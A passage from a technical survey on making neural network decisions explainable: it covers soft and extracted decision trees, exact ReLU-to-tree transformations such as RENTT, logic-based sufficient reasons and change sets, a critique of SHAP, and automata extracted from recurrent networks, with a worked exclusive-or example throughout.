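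### Soft decision trees

TREPAN was applied to problems whose features people can name. In images, a test on one pixel is weak and hard to interpret. An ordinary decision tree that tests one pixel at a time typically classifies about 88% of test images of the standard handwritten digits correctly.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced single-pixel tests with weighted sums of all the pixels. Each inner node has a list of weights w, called a filter, and a bias b. It sends an image x to the right with probability

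p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b)

and to the left otherwise. These probabilities make the tree "soft", and they also make it possible to train all the nodes at once by gradient descent, as one trains a network. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree's prediction comes from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. A penalty during training keeps nodes from sending nearly everything to one side.

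Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's output probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than the label alone, for instance that a particular 3 looks somewhat like an 8.

| Model | Test accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.21% |
| Soft tree of depth 8, trained with the network's outputs | 96.76% |
| Soft tree of depth 8, trained on the true labels only | at most 94.45% |

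Training on the network's outputs closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, but the remaining difference limits what the tree can explain. The network classifies 99.21% of the images correctly and the tree 96.76%, so they disagree on at least 2.45% of the images, and the tree makes about four times as many errors. The tree is therefore better suited to replacing the network than to explaining it.

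The filters can be displayed as images, and some are easy to interpret. At one node of a smaller tree, only 3 and 8 remain as likely answers, and the filter picks out the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Nodes near the root have to separate large groups of digits, and their filters are harder to describe. A tree of depth 8 has 255 filters of 784 weights each, or about 200,000 numbers with the biases. Explaining one decision requires at most eight of the filters, which is an improvement on the network, but the reader still has to interpret each one.

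### Trees extracted from policies

A network that plays a game or controls a machine makes a sequence of decisions, and each decision affects the inputs that follow. A tree trained on situations the network encountered may do well until its first mistake. The mistake puts it in a situation the network would have avoided, so it has no training data for that situation and is likely to make more mistakes.

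A method called DAgger deals with this by letting the tree play. It records the situations the tree gets into, asks the network what it would have done in each, adds the answers to the training data and fits a new tree. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), repeats the same loop but also weights the situations by how much is at stake:

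weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated total future reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the estimated total future reward from s if the player acts well. The weight is therefore the amount of future reward that the worst possible move would lose. In the game Pong, the weight is small while the ball is travelling away, because the paddle's movement hardly matters then, and large just before the ball arrives. A small tree cannot copy the network in every situation, so the weights train it to copy the moves that affect the score.

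Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for a version of Pong, for a simpler game based on it, and for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each tree did as well as the network it came from. They also used a computer to prove properties of the trees, including that the tree for the simpler game never loses. Their Pong trees took as input quantities such as the ball's position and speed, which the researchers supplied in place of the pixels.

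A tree can match the network's score without being faithful to its decisions. VIPER's weights allow the tree to disagree with the network whenever little depends on the move, so a path through the tree may not explain a move that the network made. The proofs about the tree are useful to someone who puts it in control, but they guarantee nothing about the network.

### Trees fitted around one decision

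A small tree is more likely to imitate a network well near one input than across all inputs. In *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (2022), Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues fit a decision tree around the input being explained, where LIME fits a linear model. They generate the neighbours with a genetic algorithm that keeps and recombines inputs close to the original, including some that the network classifies the same way and, for contrast, some that it classifies differently.

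The original input's path through the tree is a rule for the decision. Nearby paths with other answers are counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would have led to a different decision. For the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), the rule is "no if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and a counterfactual is "yes if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1", neither of which LIME's two coefficients can express.

Random neighbours can make the tree unstable, so two runs on the same input produce different rules. Guidotti and colleagues therefore generate several neighbourhoods, fit a tree to each and merge the trees into one. This makes the explanation more repeatable, though repeated runs could still produce the same inaccurate rule. Fidelity in the neighbourhood also depends on inputs generated by the method, and a path can include conditions that are unnecessary for the decision.

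### Linear regions and the tree of the example network

None of these methods uses the weights directly. The weights of a ReLU network determine a tree with exactly the same outputs, because the network is piecewise linear.

A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer is on wherever its weighted sum of the inputs, plus the bias, is greater than zero. The border between on and off is a straight line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a flat surface called a hyperplane in general. Each unit cuts the input space in two, and together the units divide it into flat-sided pieces.

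Units in deeper layers take the outputs of other units as inputs. Within one piece, each output is either zero or a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. A weighted sum of these outputs has the same form, so a deeper unit also makes a straight cut through the piece. In the neighbouring piece, a different set of units is on, so the coefficients differ and the cut runs in another direction. The pieces that remain after the last hidden layer are the linear regions.

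The same cuts can form a tree. Each ReLU unit becomes a test of whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". In deeper layers, the coefficients in each test depend on the branches already taken. At a leaf, the state of every unit is known, so the output is a single linear formula.

For the exclusive-or network, let s = x1 + x2. Unit h1 is on if s > 0 and h2 is on if s > 1, so two tests are enough. Two units could have four on/off patterns, but h2 cannot be on while h1 is off, because any number above 1 is also above 0.

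| h1 | h2 | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < s ≤ 1 | s |
| on | on | s > 1 | 2 − s |
| off | on | s ≤ 0 and s > 1 | cannot occur |

The tree first tests whether s > 0. If not, the output is 0. If so, the tree tests whether s > 1. The output is 2 − s if s > 1 and s otherwise. An output above 0.5 means "yes", so the answer is "yes" exactly when s is between 0.5 and 1.5.

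This covers every input, including values between 0 and 1, whose outputs can't be worked out from the table of four inputs. At (0.7, 0.7), for example, s is 1.4 and the output is 0.6, so the network's answer is "yes" even though both inputs are closer to 1 than to 0.

### Symbolic execution

With more units, finding the patterns by hand becomes impractical. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, explain how to do it with a technique from software verification. They first rewrite the network as an ordinary program, in which each ReLU unit becomes an "if" statement. For the exclusive-or network, the program is:

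a = x1 + x2

b = x1 + x2 − 1

if a ≤ 0 then a = 0

if b ≤ 0 then b = 0

return a − 2b

Symbolic execution runs this program without choosing numbers for x1 and x2. It keeps a formula for the current value of each variable and a list of the conditions that have held so far. At every "if" it follows both branches, adding the condition to one list and its opposite to the other. On the path where a keeps its value and b becomes 0, the output is x1 + x2 and the conditions are x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1, as in the second row of the table. ReLU networks suit the technique well because their programs have no loops and all the formulas stay linear.

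Schlüter and Nolte work through a larger network with two inputs, a and b, and seven ReLU units in two layers, which gives 128 on/off patterns. Two of the four units in the first layer compute a + 2b and a − 2b, and the other two compute the same sums with the opposite sign, so their states follow from the first pair. Removing the contradictory paths leaves a tree with 12 tests and 13 leaves.

The tree is an example of a typed affine decision structure. "Affine" means linear with a constant added, and "typed" means the structure records how many inputs and outputs it has. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, prove that the structure has the same output as the network on every input. They use an automated solver to find contradictory paths. They also merge parts of the tree that compute the same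 thing, so the result is strictly speaking a graph, in which several branches can lead to one node.

These structures can also be added, subtracted and composed. Subtracting one network's tree from another's gives a tree whose paths describe exactly where the networks differ and by how much. This tree is zero everywhere if the networks are equivalent. The time needed grows with the product of the two networks' region counts.

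That paper also uses exclusive-or as its running example, but its hand-built network computes |x1 − x2|. The network used here gives the same outputs at all four corners, but the two can differ between them. If s is at most 1, the difference is s − |x1 − x2|, which equals twice the smaller input. At (0.5, 0.5), the network used here outputs 1 and the paper's outputs 0. Fidelity measured only at the four corners would be 100% despite this difference.

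Schlüter and colleagues compared two networks in the same way. Both had the same architecture but had learned exclusive-or with different training settings. Their outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight small regions, all near the centre of the square and therefore far from the training points. Once rounded to "yes" or "no", the outputs matched in the centre and differed mainly along the borders between the two answers. A comparison on test examples would probably have found some of these disagreements, but it could not have shown that it had found them all.

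### How large the exact trees become

Every additional ReLU unit can split every existing region, so the tree for a network with n units can have up to 2^n leaves. Real networks usually stay below this limit, but Schlüter and Nolte note that both theory and measurements suggest exponential growth. They consider a complete tree infeasible for most networks of practical interest, which have at least a hundred units. They therefore propose partial trees, which expand only the paths of interest and leave the rest of the network unexpanded at the other leaves.

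In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) restrict the tree to the neighbourhood of one input, an image of a digit, to check whether small changes to the image can change the network's answer. If every possible path in the neighbourhood ends in the same digit, the tree proves that they cannot. Otherwise, the paths that end in other digits describe all the altered images in the neighbourhood that fool the network.

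Even this was too much for images with 784 pixels unless the network was very small. Nolte and colleagues therefore first reduced each image to a few numbers, using a fixed step chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. The network that received these numbers had five layers of ten units. With two numbers per image, the tree around one image of a 9 had 51 nodes, and it led to a nearly identical image that the network classified as a 5. With six numbers, the tree around an image of a 1 had about 4,600 nodes.

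The unrestricted network was 91% accurate, but the reduced network was only 74% accurate with six numbers and 46% with two. Getting back to 90% took roughly a tenth of the original 784 dimensions. The explanations therefore describe a network that was made much less accurate so that it could be explained. Nolte and colleagues also acknowledge that specialised verification tools scale better when a yes-or-no answer is enough.

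RENTT, short for Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation, limits the tree by means of data. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, begin with the same correspondence between units and tests. To get the coefficients, RENTT multiplies the weight matrices together and sets the rows of inactive units to zero:

D0 = W0

Di = Wi · Ai · Di−1

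Wi contains the weights and biases of a layer. For ReLU units, Ai is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Di expresses the sums in the next layer in terms of the original inputs, and each of its rows contains the coefficients of one test. RENTT runs the training data through the network, records which on/off patterns occur, and builds branches only for those patterns.

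Monke and colleagues applied RENTT to nine small problems. On each, the tree had the same error or accuracy as the network. The table shows some of the tree sizes, with those of Nolte and colleagues for comparison.

| Source | Hidden units | Task | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monke and colleagues | 8 + 4 | absolute value of one number | 39 |
| Monke and colleagues | 8 + 4 | progression of diabetes | 201 |
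| Monke and colleagues | 8 + 4 | rating cars | 398 |
| Monke and colleagues | 64 + 32 | type of forest cover | 7,638,684 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 5 layers of 10 | digits, 2 numbers per image, near one image | 51 |
| Nolte and colleagues | 5 layers of 10 | digits, 6 numbers per image, near one image | about 4,600 |

The function in the first row, the absolute value, has two linear pieces, −x and x, and a person would write it as a tree with one test. The trained network computes it almost perfectly, but the exact tree has 39 nodes because it reproduces every unit in the network, including units that contribute almost nothing. An exact tree can therefore be far longer than the simplest description of what the network has learned.

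Monke and colleagues also measured how run time and memory grew with the number of hidden units, using data on irises, diabetes and cars. They compared RENTT with an earlier exact method by Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020). RENTT's run time grew roughly as the number of units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, so doubling the units multiplied its run time by about 2.5 to 3. The exponent for the older method was about 19, so doubling the units multiplies its run time by about half a million. Monke and colleagues did not run a network with 10,000 hidden units, but they estimate from these curves that RENTT would need between 3 and 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for one.

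The estimate also depends on the small size of the three data sets, which have 150, 768 and 1,728 examples. Since RENTT builds a path only if some example follows it, the tree for the irises cannot have more than 150 leaves, however many units the network has. The moderate growth rates therefore reflect how many nodes it takes to cover a small data set. On the forest data, which have 581,012 examples, a network of only 96 hidden units produced a tree with over seven million nodes.

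Leaving out the unused branches also means that the tree is exact only for inputs that switch on a combination of units found in the data. The tree has no path for other inputs, and RENTT can add one only if someone has kept the original network. Monke and colleagues point out that one could remove only the impossible patterns, as typed affine decision structures do. The tree would then be exact for all inputs, but building it would take much more time and memory.

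### Feature importance from the leaves

Monke and colleagues consider their trees too complex to understand directly, because every test involves several features. They therefore compute two measures of feature importance from the leaves. A feature's effect is its coefficient in the leaf's formula, and its contribution is that coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. They average each measure over all examples in a leaf for a regional score, and over all leaves for a global one.

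At (1, 1), the formula is 2 − x1 − x2, so each input has an effect of −1 and a contribution of −1. These contributions and the constant 2 add up to the output of 0.

One backward pass gives both local scores without a tree, because the effect is the gradient and the contribution is the gradient multiplied by the input. The tree adds the borders of the region, averages over regions, and a count of the examples in each leaf, which can show where in the input space the network had little training data.

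Monke and colleagues call RENTT's scores the ground truth and measure other methods against them. On real data sets, the local scores from SHAP, LIME and a related method called BreakDown differed from RENTT's by more than 150%, and in one case by over 10,000%. Much of this gap may arise because the methods define contributions differently. SHAP and BreakDown measure them from an average prediction, while RENTT measures them from the constant in the leaf's formula. On two simple functions with known coefficients, SHAP and BreakDown agreed with RENTT apart from this offset, which Monke and colleagues chose not to correct for. They also acknowledge that importance has several meanings and that such a comparison can favour whichever meaning the researcher prefers.

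The scores correctly describe the formula the network applies to the input but, like any gradient, they can mislead about changes that move the input out of its region. At (0, 1), s is exactly 1, so the input belongs to the leaf with the formula x1 + x2, and x1 has an effect of +1. But any increase in x1 moves the input into the region where the formula is 2 − x1 − x2, and the output falls. The contribution of x1 is 0 because its value is 0, although setting it to 1 would change the answer. Reading the whole tree avoids both mistakes because it includes the formulas for both regions.

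### Short trees and exact trees

An exact tree with one test per unit can also predict the effect of interfering with the network. For example, disabling h2 means always taking the "off" branch at the tree's second test. The input (1, 1) then reaches the formula s, the output is 2, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes", as it does in the network. A tree fitted to the answers has no test that stands for h2, so it cannot make this prediction.

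Simplifying the exact tree can remove this advantage. If the engineer disables h1 instead, (1, 1) produces the pattern with h1 off and h2 on, and the output is −2(s − 1) = −2. The simplified tree has no branch for this pattern because it cannot occur in the intact network. Removing impossible patterns preserves every output of the intact network but discards information about how the network would behave if part of it were changed. RENTT's trees omit even more branches, because they also leave out possible patterns that did not occur in the data.

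The larger difficulty is that exact trees are hard to read. Poole and Mackworth's digit classifier has 512 hidden units, so its complete tree could have up to 2^512 leaves. Explaining a single image requires only one path, which can be found by running the network once to see which units are on. But that path has 512 tests, and each test is a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Together they contain 401,408 coefficients, which are exactly the weights of the network's first layer. The path therefore mostly repeats the network, although many of its tests may be unnecessary for the decision.

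TREPAN's trees had at most 15 tests on features such as a patient's age or a vote in Congress, and a person can check each test against what they know. The trees are this short because they leave out part of the network's behaviour, and they agreed with the network on between 86% and 96% of test examples. Exact trees are therefore most useful for small networks where someone needs a guarantee, such as a controller with a dozen units and a few inputs. For larger networks, a fitted tree may be the only kind short enough to read, and anyone relying on it for a particular decision should at least run the network to check that the two agree.

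## The smallest set of inputs that settles a decision

A path through a decision tree includes every test applied to an input, and some of those tests may not have affected the result. Even with a readable model, it can therefore still be unclear why a particular input led to a particular decision. Logic-based methods find a short list of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are.

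Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, use an invented bank to illustrate why a guarantee matters. The bank approves one loan and declines another, but both applicants receive the same explanation: an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. These conditions cannot explain the different results because both applicants meet them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that earlier studies of explanation methods that only query the model found such conflicts with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models.

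### Sufficient reasons and change sets

Let κ(x) be the class that a model assigns to input x, let v be the input to explain, and let c = κ(v). A set X of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with v on X gets the same class:

for all x: if xi = vi for every i in X, then κ(x) = c

The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any one feature. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation or a PI-explanation. One decision can have several minimal reasons of different sizes, so a minimal reason is not necessarily the smallest one.

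A change set, or contrastive explanation, is a minimal set Y of features that can alter the class while all other features keep their values:

there is an x with xi = vi for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

Every sufficient reason must share a feature with every change set. Otherwise one could alter the decision without changing any feature in the reason, so the reason would not be sufficient. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues proved the stronger result that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the change sets, and the change sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of those reasons. One can therefore work out all the explanations of one kind from all those of the other.

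The exclusive-or network outputs "no" at (1, 1). If inputs can only be 0 or 1, changing either x1 or x2 alone changes the output to "yes", so the change sets are {x1} and {x2}. Only {x1, x2} contains an input from each, so the one minimal sufficient reason is "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with baseline (0, 0) gave both inputs a score of zero at (1, 1).

### Finding a reason by deletion

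The standard algorithm starts with every feature in the reason. It frees each feature in turn and uses a solver to check whether any input that agrees with v on the features still in the reason gets a different class. If such an input exists, the feature goes back into the reason; otherwise it stays free.

One pass through the features is enough, because freeing more features can only make it easier to change the class, so a feature that was necessary early in the pass is still necessary at the end. The pass takes one question per feature, but the order in which the algorithm frees the features can affect which reason it finds.

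At (1, 1), the algorithm frees x1, the solver returns the counterexample (0, 1), and the algorithm fixes x1 again. The same happens with x2. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work through another network, where one feature drops out. It has a single unit, relu(x1 + x2 − 0.5), and its decision is "yes" if the unit is positive. On binary inputs, it computes "x1 or x2". At (1, 0), freeing x1 allows (0, 0), which gives "no", so x1 stays in the reason. Freeing x2 adds only (1, 1), which still gives "yes", so the reason is just "x1 = 1".

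### Superfluous conditions in decision trees

If each test in a decision tree involves only one feature, it is easy to check whether a set of fixed feature values is sufficient to guarantee the decision. The set is sufficient if, for every leaf with a different class, the fixed values contradict a test on the path to that leaf.

A tree for "x1 or x2" might test x1 first, and test x2 only if x1 is 0. The input (0, 1) follows the path "x1 = 0, x2 = 1", but x2 = 1 guarantees "yes" by itself. In the same kind of tree with n inputs, one path has n conditions, of which n − 1 are superfluous. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) calls such paths explanation-redundant. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that in its experiments, often more than 80% of the paths in trees built by state-of-the-art learners were redundant. This figure counts paths with at least one superfluous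 condition, so it doesn't show how much shorter the explanations could be. The exclusive-or tree has no redundant paths because the answer always depends on both inputs.

The deletion algorithm can shorten these paths in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) uses the conditions on the path, such as "income below 40,000", instead of the values of one input, such as "income = 31,500". The shortened path then explains every input that follows it.

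*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to decision graphs, in which branches can rejoin. It also shows that all change sets of a tree can be found in polynomial time. Each leaf with a different class yields one candidate, the set of features whose current values block the path to that leaf, so there are at most as many change sets as leaves. This makes it practical to check a declined loan for discrimination, because by the duality, gender appears in some minimal reason if and only if it appears in some change set.

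These guarantees are about the tree, and they may fail for a network that the tree imitates imperfectly.

### Why an automaton accepts or rejects a word

Researchers can also extract finite automata from networks that read sequences. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the same definitions to an automaton's decision on one word. The features are the positions in the word, and freeing a position means replacing its letter with a wildcard that matches any letter. A sufficient reason is then a pattern for which the automaton gives every matching word the same decision.

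In one example, an automaton accepts the word bbbbb. It reaches an accepting state after two letters and stays there, so someone tracing its steps would credit the first two letters. But the automaton accepts every five-letter word whose third letter is b, so that letter alone is also a sufficient reason and a shorter one.

Another automaton accepts words of a few forms, including bccc and abcd, and rejects accc. The minimal reasons for the rejection are "ac.." and "a..c", where a dot stands for any letter. The change sets are position 1, since changing it can give bccc, and positions 2 and 4, since changing both can give abcd. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also score each position by the share of minimal reasons that contain it. Here, positions 1 to 4 score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. By the same measure, both inputs of the exclusive-or network score 1 at (1, 1).

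For a deterministic automaton with m states, an alphabet Σ and a word of n letters, the deletion algorithm takes at most time proportional to |Σ|·m·n². Finding every reason can take much longer, because there can be exponentially many. Cuartas Granada and colleagues used the duality to list them, with a limit of ten minutes per run, which about 1,000 runs on maze problems reached. Their largest automaton, which combined 98 signatures of malicious network traffic, had 30,590 states. Across the benchmarks, words averaged 50 minimal reasons and 255 change sets, and reasons averaged 11 letters. The experiments measured speed and did not test whether people found the explanations useful.

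A reason also depends on what a wildcard may match. For the rejected word ceccd, the e in second place is sufficient among words of the same length. If each wildcard may match a longer string, the pattern also covers abeeee, which the automaton accepts, so the reason must be the longer "ec".

### How solvers handle ReLU networks

A network has no short list of leaves or states to check, so the solver works with its equations. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a common encoding. For a ReLU unit whose weighted sum is y, the constraints are:

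y = t − s, with t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1 then t ≤ 0

if z = 0 then s ≤ 0

Here t is the unit's output, s is how far the sum lies below zero, and z is a switch with value 0 or 1 that forces one of them to be zero. To look for a "yes" from the exclusive-or network, the solver gets these constraints for both units, together with:

x1 + x2 = t1 − s1

x1 + x2 − 1 = t2 − s2

t1 − 2·t2 > 0.5

If both inputs are fixed at 1, then t1 is 2 and t2 is 1, which contradicts the last line. If x1 is free, setting it to 0 gives t1 = 1 and t2 = 0, which satisfies every line.

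The switches have the same 2^n combinations as the on/off patterns of the exact tree. Solvers avoid listing them all by first computing rough bounds on the output over all allowed inputs. If the bounds rule out every other class, the solver stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, and bounds each again. This can still take exponential time, so practical tools set a time limit. If the solver reaches it, the algorithm keeps the feature, so the reason is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

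To make the problem easier, most work on networks lets a free feature move only a distance ε from its original value. The choice of ε changes the explanation, as the exclusive-or network shows at (1, 1) when its inputs can take any value from 0 to 1:

| Allowed change ε | Minimal sufficient reasons for "no" |
|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | the empty set |
| above 0.25, up to 0.5 | {x1}, and separately {x2} |
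| above 0.5 | {x1, x2} |

In the middle row, one can free either input but not both, so testing features separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsafe. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many features at once. They compute an upper bound on how far changing each feature can reduce the winning class's lead. They free a batch if the sum of its bounds fits within the lead, then recompute the bounds and repeat.

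They applied this to a small residual network that classifies 1,024-pixel colour photographs. One round freed about 5 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in roughly 32 minutes per image. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. The guarantee covers only changes of at most 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) covers larger networks, including a handwritten-digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units. Its method sorts pixels into three groups: those the solver proves irrelevant, those for which it finds a change of class, and those it cannot decide in time. Undecided pixels can still vary in later solver queries, which makes changes of class easier to find. On average over three digits, with ε = 0.25, the solver found a change of class for 207 of the 784 pixels and left 249 undecided.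 Each image took about 74 minutes. The usual definition took four hours and yielded 452 pixels, with no confirmed change of class.

A reason that includes more than half of an image's pixels is hard to interpret. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the definitions to recognisable concepts in the image instead of pixels, and looks for the concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. This makes the reasons shorter, but the result depends on how well the method identifies and erases each concept.

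### Reasons that cover a region

A sufficient reason for continuous inputs fixes features at exact values, so an explanation that fixes cholesterol at 243 doesn't cover someone whose level is 244. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe explanations that cover whole regions. An interval explanation gives each feature a range, and a space explanation can be any formula over the inputs that guarantees the class.

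For the exclusive-or network at (1, 1), with inputs from 0 to 1, "both inputs are at least 0.75" is an interval explanation of the answer "no". The space explanation "x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5" covers twice the area and follows the border between the answers. It also shows that a higher value of one input can make up for a lower value of the other, which separate ranges cannot express.

Kolárik and colleagues obtain such formulas by Craig interpolation. The solver first proves that "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" contradicts the network's equations combined with the answer "yes". It then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the inputs, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, that still produces the contradiction.

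Kolárik and colleagues illustrate the method on two networks, each with a single hidden layer. One has 50 hidden units and predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical features, and the other has 200 hidden units and classifies digits. Compared with an earlier pixel-based method, their tool is less sensitive to the number of inputs but more sensitive to the number of hidden layers. More general formulas tend to be longer, and the researchers often plot them for two features at a time so that someone such as a doctor can interpret them.

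### How hard the questions are

Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux (2020) compared how hard it is, in the worst case, to explain different models' decisions on binary inputs. In the table, a perceptron is a single unit with a threshold, and a completion is a way of filling in the free features.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
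| Fewest features to change the class | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions that keep the class | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be even harder, and #P-complete problems require counting solutions instead of finding one. A perceptron's smallest sufficient set of features is easy to find because each feature's worst-case effect on the sum is independent of the others, so an algorithm can free the features with the smallest effects first. In a multilayer network, even checking whether one set is sufficient is hard, and there are exponentially many sets.

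Both simpler models are easier to explain than networks in this sense, but neither is easier than the other on every question. The tree result applies to finding the smallest reason, while finding a minimal one takes only polynomial time. These results also describe the worst case. Marques-Silva (2024) stresses in *Logic-Based Explainability* that solvers often handle practical instances well.

### The logic-based critique of SHAP

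Marques-Silva and co-authors argue that SHAP can give high scores to features that are irrelevant to a decision. Their 2024 survey illustrates this with a small tree. If x1 = 1, the output is 1/2. If x1 = 0, the output is 0 unless x3 = 1, in which case it is 9/2 for x2 = 0 and 9/4 for x2 = 1. For the input (1, 1, 2), the output is 1/2 and the only minimal sufficient reason is x1 = 1, so x2 and x3 are logically irrelevant.

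Here SHAP's v(S) is the average output over those of the 12 possible inputs that agree with (1, 1, 2) on the known features S:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 13/16 |
| x1, with or without others | 1/2 |
| x2 | 5/8 |
| x3 | 1/4 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/4 |

The formula then gives x1 a score of 0, x2 a score of −1/16 and x3 a score of −1/4. Both irrelevant features therefore score higher in absolute terms than x1, which settles the decision. x1 scores zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Learning x1 first lowers the average from 13/16 to 1/2, but learning it after x3 raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2.

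SHAP scores correctly measure how each value moves the average prediction, and x3 = 2 does rule out the two largest outputs for someone who doesn't yet know x1. But this doesn't justify the common practice of reading the scores as reasons for the decision.

One can also keep Shapley's formula and change v(S). If v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, x1 scores 1 and the other features score 0. The problem in this example therefore comes from averaging outputs. Marques-Silva describes current efforts to unify scores with sufficient reasons. The example also uses a hand-built tree, so it shows that such rankings are possible but not how common they are in trained models.

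The logical notion of relevance has its own weakness. It counts a feature as relevant if the feature belongs to any minimal reason, even if the feature affects the answer only for a combination of values that never occurs in practice.

### When most inputs never occur

A sufficient reason must hold for every possible input, even unrealistic ones such as a pregnant man or an image of random noise. Suppose that in the exclusive-or network x2 is 1 only when x1 is 1, so (0, 1) cannot occur. At (1, 1), x2 = 1 is then enough to guarantee "no" among the inputs that can occur. The strict definition still requires x1 = 1 as well, but only to rule out (0, 1).

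Whether this is too strict depends on the use. A faulty sensor may well give a safety controller a combination of inputs that no one expected, and the guarantee should cover it. An applicant who wants to know why a bank declined a loan gains nothing from conditions that matter only for applicants who could not exist. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe restricting the input space as an open challenge, with only preliminary work so far. Keeping changes within ε of an image excludes most noise, but also most other real photographs.

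Another approach allows exceptions. Wäldchen and colleagues (2021) proposed sets that preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability δ when the other features are random:

P(κ(x) = c, given xi = vi for every i in X) ≥ δ

This can shorten explanations, but it is harder to compute because it involves counting completions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider exact computation impractical for most models. A relaxed version is feasible for decision trees, but its guarantees of quality are weak.

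The deletion algorithm is also no longer guaranteed to return a minimal set. For example, the rule "yes if x1 and x2 are both 1" gives "no" at (1, 0). With uniformly random inputs and δ = 0.7, an algorithm that tries x2 first will keep it, because freeing x2 while x1 is fixed lowers the probability of "no" to 1/2. It then frees x1 and stops with "x2 = 0". But the empty set also meets the threshold, since three of the four inputs give "no".

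The empty set causes a more serious problem when one decision is much more common than the other. If a fraud detector flags 1% of transactions, then for any transaction it lets through, the empty set preserves the decision with 99% probability. With δ = 0.95, the shortest explanation would list no features, even if one particular feature kept that transaction from being flagged.

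## Finite automata extracted from sequence models

Decision trees and sufficient reasons suit networks with a fixed list of inputs. Many networks read sequences of any length, such as sentences or records of network traffic. A finite automaton can describe such a network's behaviour because the automaton's rules cover sequences of every length.

### Automata and recurrent networks

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has an alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It reads a string one symbol at a time, beginning in the start state and using the transition function to move to the next state, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A language is any set of strings, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

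Parity is the language of all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. On strings of two symbols, it is the same as exclusive-or. Its automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state whenever it reads a 1, stays where it is when it reads a 0, and accepts if it finishes in "odd".

A recurrent neural network also reads one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, its state vector h, and computes a new vector from the old one and the next symbol x. After the last symbol, a classifier turns the vector into "yes" or "no". Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) note in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that one can therefore treat a recurrent network as a deterministic state machine. It may have infinitely many states, because the numbers in h vary continuously.

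The exclusive-or network can serve as the update rule if one of its inputs is the previous state and the other is the next symbol:

new h = relu(h + x) − 2·relu(h + x − 1)

If h starts at 0, it is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the network has read an odd number of 1s, so this recurrent network is a two-state automaton.

Trained weights are rarely so exact. Suppose training produced a network that also multiplies the result by 0.99 at every step. After a 1, h is 0.99, and every 0 that follows shrinks it by 1%. The answer is still "yes" after 67 zeros, but the 68th brings h down to 0.4998, below the threshold of 0.5, and the answer changes to "no". The network therefore computes parity on short strings but not on all longer ones.

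### Cutting the state space into cells

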